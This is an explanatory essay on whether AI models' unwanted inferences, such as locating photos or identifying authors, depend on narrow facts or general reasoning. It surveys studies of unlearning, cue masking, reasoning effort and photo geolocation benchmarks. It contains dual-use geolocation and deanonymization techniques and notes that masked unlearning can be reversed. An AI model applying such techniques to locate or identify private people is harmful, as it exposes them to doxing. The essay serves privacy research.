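# Do unwanted AI inferences depend on narrow knowledge or on general reasoning?

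## Unwanted inferences, and what it costs to suppress them

An unwanted inference is a conclusion that an AI model can draw from its input, but that the person concerned or the model's developer does not want it to draw or disclose. For example, a model might infer where a holiday photo was taken, who wrote a forum comment, or that two accounts in a batch of anonymous reviews belong to the same person.

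A photo of an ordinary road can be enough to identify the country. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected written explanations from three expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street-level photo was taken. One photo shows a road with snow poles in the distance and faint dashed lines along its outer edges. The player wrote that snow poles are common in the Nordic countries, which leaves only a few candidates. The player then chose Norway because the dashes are long and, by the player's account, only Norway paints long ones, while Sweden's are short. The Norwegian Armed Forces' guide *Driving in Norway* confirms that the country has broken white edge lines on roads too narrow for a centre line, but it doesn't give their length, so the contrast with Sweden rests on the player's word.

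The poles and the dashes are cues, features of the input that provide evidence about the answer. To infer Norway from them, a player or a model has to notice them, know which countries have them, and put the two facts together.

The models that do this with photos are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A visual encoder turns the image into numbers, and a text generator works from those numbers and the user's question. The encoder can lose a cue before the model applies any knowledge or reasoning to it. Talreja and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested, which date from 2025, failed to mention small details such as the snow poles and the dashes. They suspect that the encoder loses such details when it shrinks the image.

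Whether an inference is unwanted depends on who draws it and about whom. In 1906 Frederick Cook offered a photo as proof that he had climbed Denali, and other people helped discredit him by working out that it showed a different mountain. Investigative journalists locate photos the same way today. But Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, point out that a selfie meant to show off a haircut may also reveal a house number. They also note that California law treats device data that place a person within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) as sensitive personal information. "Norway" is far less precise than that, but identifying a street takes the same sort of steps.

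An unwanted inference also differs from a model repeating private data it memorised in training. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commenter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, an OpenAI model, inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The inference required knowledge of hook turns, but no previous exposure to the comment or anything else about its author. Memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, as Staab and colleagues observe, whereas inference works on any text given to the model.

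Deleting a person's records from the training data doesn't always prevent a model from inferring private facts about them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who removes one person's records and retrains the model from scratch. A user then gives the new model that person's address and demographic details. Because the model has learned from the records of similar people, it can still make a revealing guess about the person's health, even though it contains nothing private about them.

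### Two hypotheses about what an inference needs

On one hypothesis, an unwanted inference depends on narrow knowledge, meaning facts that are useful for that inference and little else. Someone who reasons very well but has never learned about edge lines cannot infer from the dashes that a road is in Norway. If a developer deleted that fact, the model could no longer make the inference, but it would write code and explain contracts as well as before, because those tasks don't require knowing the length of the dashes on Norwegian roads.

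Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Germany" for a photo taken in Czechia, and mistook a white roadside post with an orange reflector for the standard German design. That one factual error seems to have been enough to spoil the answer. But Talreja and colleagues also found that models tend to pick a place first and supply the evidence afterwards, so the post may have had little to do with the guess.

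There is also some evidence from inside the models that a model can lose facts and keep much of its logical reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that store memorised examples, and edited them out. The edited language models got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but they kept their general logical reasoning and could still answer factual questions when the prompt supplied the facts. However, the edit damaged factual recall in general. Removing knowledge of one narrow subject, such as bollards, while keeping another, such as botany, would take a much more precise method.

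The rival hypothesis is that the inference depends on general reasoning, meaning abilities used across subjects, such as weighing evidence, eliminating candidates and combining cues. If so, anything that leaves a model unable to make the inference will also make it worse at other tasks. A model that cannot get from several weak signs to a likely explanation will fail to locate the road, trace a software fault or suggest a diagnosis.

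In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in the context of dangerous chemistry and hacking. They argue that knowledge is typically localised, while a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge interacting and is spread across the model's parameters. Even after a developer removes a particular chemical synthesis route, the model may rebuild it from the harmless chemistry it retains. They describe what could happen in those fields, but do not measure how often it happens with photos or forum posts.

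In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, asked how one could build an AI that predicts everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. He expected simple attempts to fail because most facts are linked to many others. The AI might end up with something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. His other example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a familiar rule shows that it is divisible by 9, and multiplying 3 by 111 also shows that it is not prime. To avoid learning this, the mathematician would have to give up the rule and perhaps some multiplication.

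The road example is similar. If a developer deletes every fact about dashed edge lines from a model, the model can still use the yellow centre line on wider Norwegian roads, which according to the Norwegian Armed Forces sets the country's markings apart from the rest of Europe. If the developer deletes that fact too, the snow poles, trees and houses remain as clues, and facts about trees and houses have many more uses than facts about road paint.

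Yudkowsky conceded that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice, which seems right for most privacy purposes. Someone who posts a road photo gains some privacy if the model can no longer narrow the location further than "northern Europe", even if some knowledge of Norway remains in the model.

### Narrow against broad, knowledge against reasoning

The two hypotheses conflate two distinctions. The first is between knowledge and reasoning, meaning facts and what a model does with them. The second is between narrow and broad, meaning how much useful work depends on a fact or an ability. Knowledge and reasoning can each be narrow or broad.

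| | Narrow: of use for the inference and little else | Broad: of use for much other work |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Which countries use a given bollard | Which plants grow in which climates |
| **Reasoning** | Matching the angles of a ridge and a road to a map | Weighing evidence and eliminating candidates |

Broad world knowledge, in the upper right cell, consists of facts that support both the unwanted inference and many legitimate tasks. A developer could in principle delete these facts, but a model that did not know which plants grow where would be little help to a gardener or an ecologist. Knowledge of languages and architecture belongs in the same cell. A model that could not tell Czech from Slovak would have more trouble locating a street, but it would also be a poor translator. So even when an unwanted inference requires only facts, removing them can make the model worse at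 legitimate tasks.

The example of narrow reasoning comes from a GeoGuessr expert who had already settled on Argentina, probably the Córdoba mountains. The expert then compared the angles of the ridge and the road with the map and found one road that fitted well, Provincial Route 1 in San Luis. This is a procedure more than a fact, and few people would need it except to locate photos. But it probably rests on ordinary spatial reasoning, so a model that lost the procedure might work it out again.

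The players cite both narrow facts and broad cues in their explanations. They mention infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. The instructions Talreja and colleagues gave them suggest why narrow facts are tempting to delete. In those instructions, concrete roads together with electricity poles that carry a single insulator imply the Philippines, while an arid climate narrows down the location only slightly. Deleting a model's knowledge of the insulators would therefore make a photo that shows them much harder to locate, but it wouldn't protect a photo of dry hills.

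Deciding how much to delete is hard even when the target is a single fictional character. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an image model to stop producing Spiderman. If the developer removes only the copyrighted pictures, the model may still piece the character together from the remaining data. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than the developer intended.

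How narrow a piece of knowledge is depends on what else people want the model to do. The Norwegian Armed Forces explain the broken edge line because a driver who sees it should take care with oncoming traffic, and a chatbot that helps tourists plan a road trip needs this fact. The bollards and dashes count as narrow only because most users will never ask about them.

Whether knowledge and reasoning rely on shared or separable mechanisms inside a model is still an open question, according to *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025). Results from *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tentatively suggest that the two differ. The benchmark tests 23 vision-language models on 282 tasks in Google Street View. Some tasks depend mainly on knowledge and others on moving around to gather information, and the models rank differently on the two kinds. This support is indirect because moving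 around a scene is not the same as weighing evidence. Experiments that vary the cues or the facts available to a model are a better test.

### Measuring the cost

Suppression cost is the useful capability that a model loses for a given reduction in the unwanted inference:

suppression cost = (useful score before − useful score after) ÷ (inference accuracy before − inference accuracy after)

Researchers already measure something close to the numerator of this fraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. That number alone does not show how much safer the model became. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by setting a safety target first and measuring the capability lost in reaching it. Dividing by the reduction serves the same purpose when two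 models end up at different levels.

In a hypothetical example, two models each name the right country for 80% of road photos, and the developer then reduces their accuracy to 30%.

| | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|
| Country accuracy, before and after | 80% → 30% | 80% → 30% |
| Score on useful tasks, before and after | 70 → 69 | 70 → 55 |
| Suppression cost | 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02 | 15 ÷ 50 = 0.30 |

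Model A loses 0.02 points of useful score for each percentage point of accuracy removed, and model B loses fifteen times as much. Model A seems to have relied on narrow knowledge. Model B might have relied on general reasoning or on broad world knowledge, and the ratio alone is not enough to determine which.

The suppression cost can also change as the inference falls. Suppose the developer of model A reduces the inference further, from 30% to 10%, and the useful score falls from 69 to 60. In this second stretch the model loses 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45, points of useful score per percentage point, compared with an average of 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14, over both stretches. A real model might well behave like this if the narrow facts went first and only its knowledge of plants, buildings and languages were left. A single figure for suppression cost would hide this change, so a fair comparison has to state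 how far the inference fell.

The measured loss of usefulness also depends heavily on which tasks the score includes. A set of mathematics problems would not detect the loss of botanical knowledge. Bogen and colleagues warn that unlearning (deleting knowledge from a model after training) can change a model's answers on apparently unrelated subjects, so the score needs to cover more than subjects closely related to the deleted facts. If the journalists' work counts as useful, a model that can no longer tell where a photo was taken is less useful even when every other score holds steady. The damage may also add up when a developer removes one inference after another because, as Barez and colleagues note, each round of unlearning starts from a model that the previous round has already degraded.

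### Withholding an answer and being unable to reach it

A model may fail to name Norway because it cannot work out the country, or because it can but withholds the answer. The two can look identical to the user. Luo and colleagues faced this problem when they asked models for the addresses where photos were taken and counted how often each model gave a checkable answer. Anthropic's Claude models gave one so rarely that the researchers left them out of a comparison with human guessers. A low answer rate does not show whether a model could have identified the location.

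Bogen and colleagues draw the same distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs. They use "suppression" only for outputs, whereas suppression cost applies to both approaches. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to keep it out of the answers. Complete removal is hard to guarantee and may make the model less useful, so keeping knowledge out of the answers is more practical.

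The distinction between making a model unable to draw an inference and training it to refuse weakens the general-reasoning hypothesis in one respect. If the inference rests on general reasoning, removing the ability will harm other work that uses the same reasoning, but training the model to refuse leaves that reasoning intact. The harm then comes mostly from mistaken refusals, such as when a model will not help a traveller identify a mountain in her own photo.

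The developer gives up certainty, because the model can still reach the answer and reveal it in other ways. *InferPriv* (2026) tests a related problem, in which a personalised assistant handles routine messages and the recipient tries to guess sensitive facts about the user from its replies. Across five models, leaks through clues exceeded direct disclosures by 16.8 percentage points on average, even when the recipient had only one guess per reply. Instructions to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leak, but leaks through clues persisted.

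Unlearning does not always avoid this problem. According to Barez and colleagues, unlearning methods that rely on fine-tuning (a further round of training) typically mask a capability and leave most of the underlying mechanism intact. More fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data can be enough to restore the "deleted" knowledge. A low suppression cost measured just after this kind of unlearning may therefore mean only that the model has lost very little and can still make the unwanted inference.

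## Tests that separate knowledge from reasoning

A model's score on a set of road photos doesn't show whether the model needed special facts, general reasoning or both. To find out, a researcher has to change the cues, the facts or the reasoning and see whether the score changes. Researchers can do this in several ways, each of which can mislead.

### Hiding cues

In cue masking, a researcher hides or alters one cue in the input and measures how the model's accuracy changes. With road photos, this could mean painting over every bollard and running the model again. The researcher also needs a control in which a patch of the same size covers an unimportant part of each photo, because the patch itself might confuse the model.

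If the model depends on narrow knowledge, hiding the bollards should reduce its accuracy a lot, while hiding the plants should make little difference. If it depends on combining many cues, hiding any one of them should reduce accuracy only slightly, and accuracy should decline gradually as more are hidden.

A small drop in accuracy is easy to misread, though, because a model can use one cue in place of another. Suppose a model names the right country for 80% of photos. Its accuracy falls to 75% with the bollards hidden, 74% with the road markings hidden, and 40% with both hidden. A researcher who hid one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the model barely used either. Hiding cues in combination avoids this mistake but takes many more runs.

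Masking also can't show how much the model relied on knowledge or on reasoning to use a cue. A large drop after the bollard is masked shows that the bollard mattered, but the model may have needed a good deal of reasoning to use it.

### Supplying the missing facts

A researcher can also retest a model on the photos it got wrong, with the relevant facts added to the prompt. For the Norwegian road, the prompt might include a table of edge markings in thirty countries. If the model now succeeds, it probably lacked the facts before. If it still fails, it may be unable to combine the facts with what is in the photo. The table has to cover many countries because a note about Norway alone would give away the answer, but even a table like this would still give the model a clue that the edge of the road is worth examining.

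A model that succeeds with the table may have already stored the facts but failed to retrieve them without it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. With its reasoning mode off, the model answered without writing out intermediate steps and named the wrong person. With reasoning on, it listed the kings and answered correctly. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and added the list the model had generated to the prompt, after removing any statement that gave away the answer. The model answered correctly with this list, but meaningless text of similar length did not help.

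Failure is also ambiguous, even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models sometimes rely on what they remember even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. With photos, the visual encoder may also have lost the dashes, and a table of road markings would then not help. The researcher can check for this by describing the dashes in words.

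### Memorisation probes and new material

A model may identify a well-known commenter only because its training data included the answer. A memorisation probe tests for this by giving the model only a label or name, such as a username without the posts. If the model can still name the person, its success with the full posts is weak evidence that it can infer identity from them. Researchers can also test the model on material written after its training cutoff, such as recent posts. A sharp fall in accuracy on new material suggests that the model had been recalling particular cases.

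If a model stays accurate on new cases, it is not just recalling those cases, but it may still depend on narrow knowledge. A photo taken yesterday shows the same kinds of bollard as one taken five years ago, so a model that relies entirely on bollards will do equally well on both.

A probe can miss memorised material if it uses only one wording. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text, which typically works only if the wording changes little. A probe can also wrongly suggest memorisation. A username such as "oslo_cyclist" is itself a cue, and a model could guess the city from it without having seen the account. Tests on new material can also mislead, because this year's photos may be easier due to better cameras, or may show streets that look just as they did in the training data.

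New questions also go out of date. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents. But Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthWorlds* that Llama 3.3 70B, a later model from Meta, scores over 26 out of 100 without them. Their design does not need a constant supply of new material.

### The same questions with invented names

Gu and colleagues built two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each from about 161,000 linked facts in Wikidata, a public database. One collection uses real names, and the other replaces them with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The researchers also changed the dates but kept the same sentences and links between facts.

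They then wrote 1,200 questions that require several facts in a row. One asks for the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. A model can answer "George Vancouver" from memory, but in the invented world it has to find the birthplace and the namesake in the documents. Both versions require the same steps, so the difference between the scores measures what the stored facts contribute:

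knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

The researchers tested six models and scored each answer by how closely its wording matched that of the correct answer. Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and close to zero on those with invented names. When the prompt contained all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, this gap disappeared, and some scores were higher with invented names. Gu and colleagues think that remembered facts had interfered with the models' use of the documents.

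The results were different when a search tool had to find the documents. A single search widened the advantage by 4.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and by 1.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini, compared with having no documents. The search tool, which itself uses a language model, found fewer of the right documents in the invented world, so part of the measured advantage came from the tool rather than the model under test.

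In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by following links. When they could see only the links, the advantage was about 20 to 30 points. It shrank but did not disappear when they could also read each page's text, because they could still use remembered facts as shortcuts. One model, looking for a page about Brussels, chose a link to Ghent because Ghent is in Belgium, a fact that no page it had visited mentioned.

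The experiments cover one pair of collections and two tasks, and Gu and colleagues accept that other collections could give different results. A more serious limitation for unwanted inferences is that invented names rule out only knowledge of particular people, places and organisations. The models can still use general facts, such as that hospitals have doctors and universities train them. A good score in the invented world may therefore depend on this broad knowledge as well as general reasoning.

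An invented name doesn't always hide the real person. In one check, the researchers asked a model to act as a detective and identify the real subject of a page from its dates, relationships and achievements. This is an attempt at deanonymization, or finding the real person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record.

### Varying the reasoning effort

Many recent models let the user turn reasoning on or off, or set how much of it the model does. The weights are the same at every setting, so the stored knowledge is too. Accuracy should therefore rise with reasoning effort if an inference depends on general reasoning, and change little if it depends on narrow knowledge, such as recognizing a particular type of bollard.

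However, extra reasoning effort also helps models recall facts. Gekhman and colleagues gave three models 2,000 factual questions, most of which required only a single fact, and collected up to 100 answers to each. All three models found the right answer to more questions with reasoning on. On one of the two question sets, the open model Qwen3-32B nearly doubled the share of questions it got right at least once. Reasoning did not clearly help more on complex questions than on simple ones, although the set contained few complex ones.

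The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original text. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Many copies of the sentence helped more than one copy, so the model was benefiting from the extra computation. The filler always helped less than real reasoning, and the researchers attribute much of the remaining gain to the model writing down related facts, as it did with the kings of Nepal.

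Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling the open model GPT-OSS-20B to "think step-by-step" raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by just over one point each, but did not improve its mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suspect that training had already taught the model to reason well about mathematics but not when recalling facts.

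A rise in photo accuracy could come from better recall of road markings. To check, a researcher can ask the model plain factual questions at the same settings, such as which countries paint long edge dashes. If photo accuracy rises much more than recall of the relevant facts, reasoning is the more likely cause. If photo accuracy doesn't change, the result is also hard to interpret, because a model may do simple reasoning internally without writing it down.

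### Comparing many models

Another test compares many models' scores on an unwanted inference, such as working out where a photo was taken, with their scores on general benchmarks to see which rise together. If the inference depends on general reasoning, the models that reason best should also be the best at locating photos. If it depends on narrow knowledge, there should be exceptions, such as a small model trained specifically on street-level photos that beats much stronger general models.

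The main difficulty in separating knowledge from reasoning is that larger models tend to be better at both. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether models can recall differing accounts of little-known subjects. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers to 5.48% of the questions on average, whereas the best model with more than a trillion parameters reached 52.38%. So if models that reason well also locate photos well, the reason may be that they know more about roads and plants. Comparing models with similar knowledge but different reasoning ability would be more informative, if researchers can find enough of them.

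A benchmark's name can also be misleading. *Measuring AI Reasoning* discusses a question from the "logical fallacies" part of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions. The question largely tests whether a model remembers the definition of one fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Because most tasks involve both retrieval and reasoning, Wang and colleagues place 24 benchmarks on a continuum according to how much a model has to transform the facts it retrieves.

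Refusals distort the comparison further. A strong model that withholds addresses will look worse at finding them than a weak model that always guesses.

### Removing the knowledge

Removal is the test closest to what a developer wants to do. The researcher deletes the facts about bollards, then measures how well the model makes the unwanted inference, how well it performs unrelated tasks, and how quickly it relearns what it lost. If the inference depends on narrow knowledge, the model should become much worse at it but keep its other skills. If the model can reason from the remaining cues, it should still make the inference, and any edit strong enough to stop it should also damage other skills.

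Merullo and colleagues edited a model to remove memorised text. The effect on unrelated skills varied widely, so the choice of which skills to test matters. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, 93–99% on factual questions with the source text in the prompt, 74–86% on factual questions without it, and 66–74% on arithmetic. A researcher who measured only logical reasoning would have missed the largest loss, which was in arithmetic.

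The edit also affected some facts much more than others. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. Merullo and colleagues link the difference to how often such facts occur in training data. Facts about bollards are probably rare too, so even a fairly crude edit might remove them before it removes common knowledge about plants or buildings.

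A wrong answer after the edit does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because rewording the question or asking it in another language often brings back supposedly forgotten material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should speak of unlearning only when the edited model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data in question. A model that had never learned about bollards would still sometimes recognise Norway from its trees and houses. If an edited model never does, the edit has probably taught it to avoid the answer or damaged something else. Retraining a large model for comparison is expensive, so in practice the comparison may have to use a small one.

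Barez and colleagues list resistance to relearning among the things to measure after an edit. A researcher could retrain the model on half of the deleted bollard facts and test it on the other half. If the other half also comes back, and does so faster than a model that never had those facts can learn them, the edit had only made them hard to reach. Testing the facts used in the retraining would not show this, because the model could have learned them again.

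Researchers can also disable parts of a model involved in recall or in reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, disabling the recall parts sharply reduced factual accuracy but left reasoning unaffected, and disabling the reasoning parts had the opposite effect. The experiment used only 60 questions, 30 of each kind, and the reasoning questions were mostly puzzles from a linguistics olympiad. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies internal features that distinguish reasoning tasks from memory tasks, and shows that adjusting these features changes models' performance on reasoning tasks. Both results suggest that the two abilities are at least partly separable when the tasks are chosen to need mainly one of them, although locating a photo usually needs both.

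### When knowledge and reasoning are both necessary

There is often no answer to how much of an inference is due to knowledge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher can give a model the facts about road markings or withhold them, and can make its reasoning strong or weak. The table shows how often the model names the right country in each case.

| | Weak reasoning | Strong reasoning |
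|---|---|---|
| **Facts absent** | 10% | 10% |
| **Facts present** | 10% | 80% |

The model does better than 10% only when it has both the facts and strong reasoning. Whichever the researcher adds second therefore accounts for the whole 70-point gain. The share due to knowledge is 0% if the facts are added first and 100% if they are added second. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but it would give 50% for any task with this pattern, so the average doesn't measure anything specific to road photos.

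How much the facts improve accuracy depends on the quality of the reasoning, so knowledge has no well-defined share of the gain. It would have one if the two effects did not interact. Suppose accuracy was 10% with neither the facts nor strong reasoning, 60% with the facts alone, 30% with strong reasoning alone and 80% with both. The facts would then add 50 percentage points and strong reasoning 20, whichever was added first, and knowledge would account for 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%, of the gain.

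In *SynthWorlds*, the advantage from stored facts depended on what the prompt supplied, which is a real interaction, although of a different kind. The advantage was about 20 points when the models had no documents, and zero or negative when the prompt supplied the facts.

Suppression cost avoids the problem because it doesn't require dividing credit between the facts and the reasoning. For example, the model in the table that has both the facts and strong reasoning might score 70 on useful tasks.

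| Change to the model | Country accuracy | Useful score | Suppression cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the facts | 80% → 10% | 70 → 69 | 1 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.014 |
| Weaken the reasoning | 80% → 10% | 70 → 40 | 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43 |

Both changes reduce the inference equally, but weakening the reasoning does thirty times as much damage. An inference can therefore depend completely on general reasoning and still be suppressed with little damage, if it also requires a narrow fact that the model cannot replace with another cue. A developer needs to find which of the inference's requirements can be removed with the least damage.

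### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Asking a model how it reached its answer is much easier than testing it, but the explanation may not be accurate. Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to settle on an answer before giving reasons, so a model that writes "the dashes are long, so this is Norway" may have chosen Norway first. The filler experiment also shows that computation can improve an answer without leaving any trace in the text, since "Let me think." contains no reasons.

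A sound explanation also doesn't guarantee that the model can carry out the steps. Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged a model's arithmetic without changing its explanation of a word problem about sheep. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then gave the total as 260, and the edited one gave 220.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, tried to make such explanations more informative. They used examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o to train small open models to mark each step of their written explanations as memory or reasoning. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 78.0% of StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with 76.7% under the best competing training method. Shuffling the two markers during training lowered its average accuracy across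 three question sets from 82.3% to 79.8%, so the distinction helped the model somewhat.

The markers indicated less reliably what each step contained. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that 94% of the memory steps on StrategyQA stated facts, but that only 71% of the reasoning steps contained reasoning. GPT-4o attributed 98.3% of the wrong answers on StrategyQA to faulty reasoning.

That figure depends heavily on how the judge attributes errors to missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. In an example from another question set, the model was asked where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and missed the answer, a bank. Jin and colleagues call this a reasoning error because everything the model recalled was accurate. But the model had not recalled that banks use revolving doors for security, and a different judge could reasonably call that missing knowledge. Jin and colleagues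 acknowledge that steps in longer chains of reasoning may not divide neatly into recall and reasoning. Wang and colleagues object that this kind of training also changes how the model works, so the results may not apply to the original model.

The written reasons are still worth reading. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on one question set. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the claims were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. A smaller gap remained when they compared answers to the same question. If a model cites the dashes as its reason for choosing Norway, a researcher can hide the dashes and see whether the answer changes.

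## Locating photographs: what models and expert players rely on

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) examines how AI models could help with surveillance and weapons development. In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photos were taken. The photos had precise location tags, which the researchers hid from the models and used to score the guesses. They sampled the photos by continent and left out images that are impossible to locate, such as vector art and extreme close-ups. The models had no search engine, map or other tool, so they had to rely on the photo and on what they had learned in training.

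The table gives each model's median distance error. Half of a model's guesses fall within this distance of the true location. All the models are Anthropic's except Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Median distance error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
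| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but its share of guesses within 1 km is only about a third higher. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from finding the right city or region rather than the exact spot. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, yet Kimi K3 gets within 1 km about 1.7 times as often. Perhaps Kimi K3 recognises more individual places but does no better than Sonnet 5 on photos it doesn't recognise.

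Anthropic had no human scores for these photos, so it used scores from *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), which reports 458 GeoGuessr matches played by a specialised location system. The median error was 151 km for the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. By these figures, both Mythos models beat the Champion Division, and Opus 5 is roughly level with the Master Division.

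The human figures are only a proxy because the players had a different task. They saw Street View scenes, which always show a road or path, while the Flickr photos vary much more. The players could also look around and move, which gave them more information than a single photo. But GeoGuessr makes the locations harder with every round, and Haas and colleagues report that this made their system's errors larger in the matches than on an ordinary test set. These differences don't all favour the same side, so the comparison can't establish whether the models are better than expert players at locating holiday photos.

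The Flickr photos had been public for years, so a model might have seen some of them in training, along with their locations. Anthropic therefore also tested the models on photos from after their training cutoff. It reports similar results but gives no figures. If the results were similar, the models were not mainly recalling individual photos.

The models may still have been recalling places from their training data. Haas and colleagues checked how many locations in older benchmarks were within 100 metres of a photo in the large Flickr collection they used for training. The share was between 58% and 77% for four of the benchmarks, but only 8% for a fifth, which consisted of Street View images. People often photograph the same squares and viewpoints, so a model can learn to recognise a place from other people's photos even if a particular photo of it is new.

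### The Stags Head pub

One of Anthropic's examples is a photo of a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5's reasoning became confused and it answered Melbourne.

To locate the pub, a model has to read the name, recall that Cape Town has a pub with that name, and compare the possible cities with the rest of the scene. Sonnet 5 might have failed because it had never learned about the Cape Town pub, or because it had learned about both pubs and chose the famous one. Opus 5's answer is harder to explain. It may have recognized that the scene didn't look like New Zealand without identifying Cape Town as an alternative. Showing both models the photo again with a list of cities that have a Stags Head would help separate missing knowledge from poor use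 of it.

Anthropic says that the large improvement from Opus 5 to the Mythos models "seems to stem from improvements in world knowledge and vision". The pub example fits this explanation, and so do two other results in the same study. Opus 5 was better than the Mythos models at writing guidance software for simulated attack drones. Its software hit the target in 20% of launches, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview and 10% for Mythos 5. Since Opus 5 is not weaker at everything, general problem-solving is less likely to explain its larger errors on photos. The three models were also almost equally good at locating people from written posts with a search tool, which suggests that the difference on photos comes from vision, or from facts that a search could have supplied.

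But Anthropic did not vary the cues, the facts or the amount of reasoning to see which mattered. The Mythos models may differ from Opus 5 in many ways, and the pub is one example chosen from 6,000 photos. Better reasoning could also have helped, for instance by making the Mythos models less likely to settle on the first plausible place.

Even if world knowledge explains the whole improvement, a developer might not be able to remove that knowledge without making the model less useful. The fact that Cape Town has a pub called the Stags Head is very narrow, and a model could lose it without anyone noticing, but deleting it would protect only photos of that pub. To protect photos of pubs in general, a developer would have to delete most of what the model knows about which businesses are where, and travellers looking for somewhere to eat need that knowledge.

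Older models made a similar mistake with a photo showing a beach hotel in Noordwijk, a Dutch seaside town, and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat gave the photo to several models. Most identified the Netherlands, but many relied on the Ferris wheel and chose Scheveningen, another seaside town.

### The 2025 tests of o3

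AI's ability to locate photos attracted wide attention in April 2025, when people began sharing guesses by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photo of a beach with few distinguishing features, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The blogger Scott Alexander then tested it on photos that looked even harder to place, and described the tests in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*.

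| Photo | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest of the US |
| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
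| The house with the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The photo of the plain came from Street View, and the rest were Alexander's own, which he had never put online. He removed the metadata by taking screenshots, and flipped the pictures horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View.

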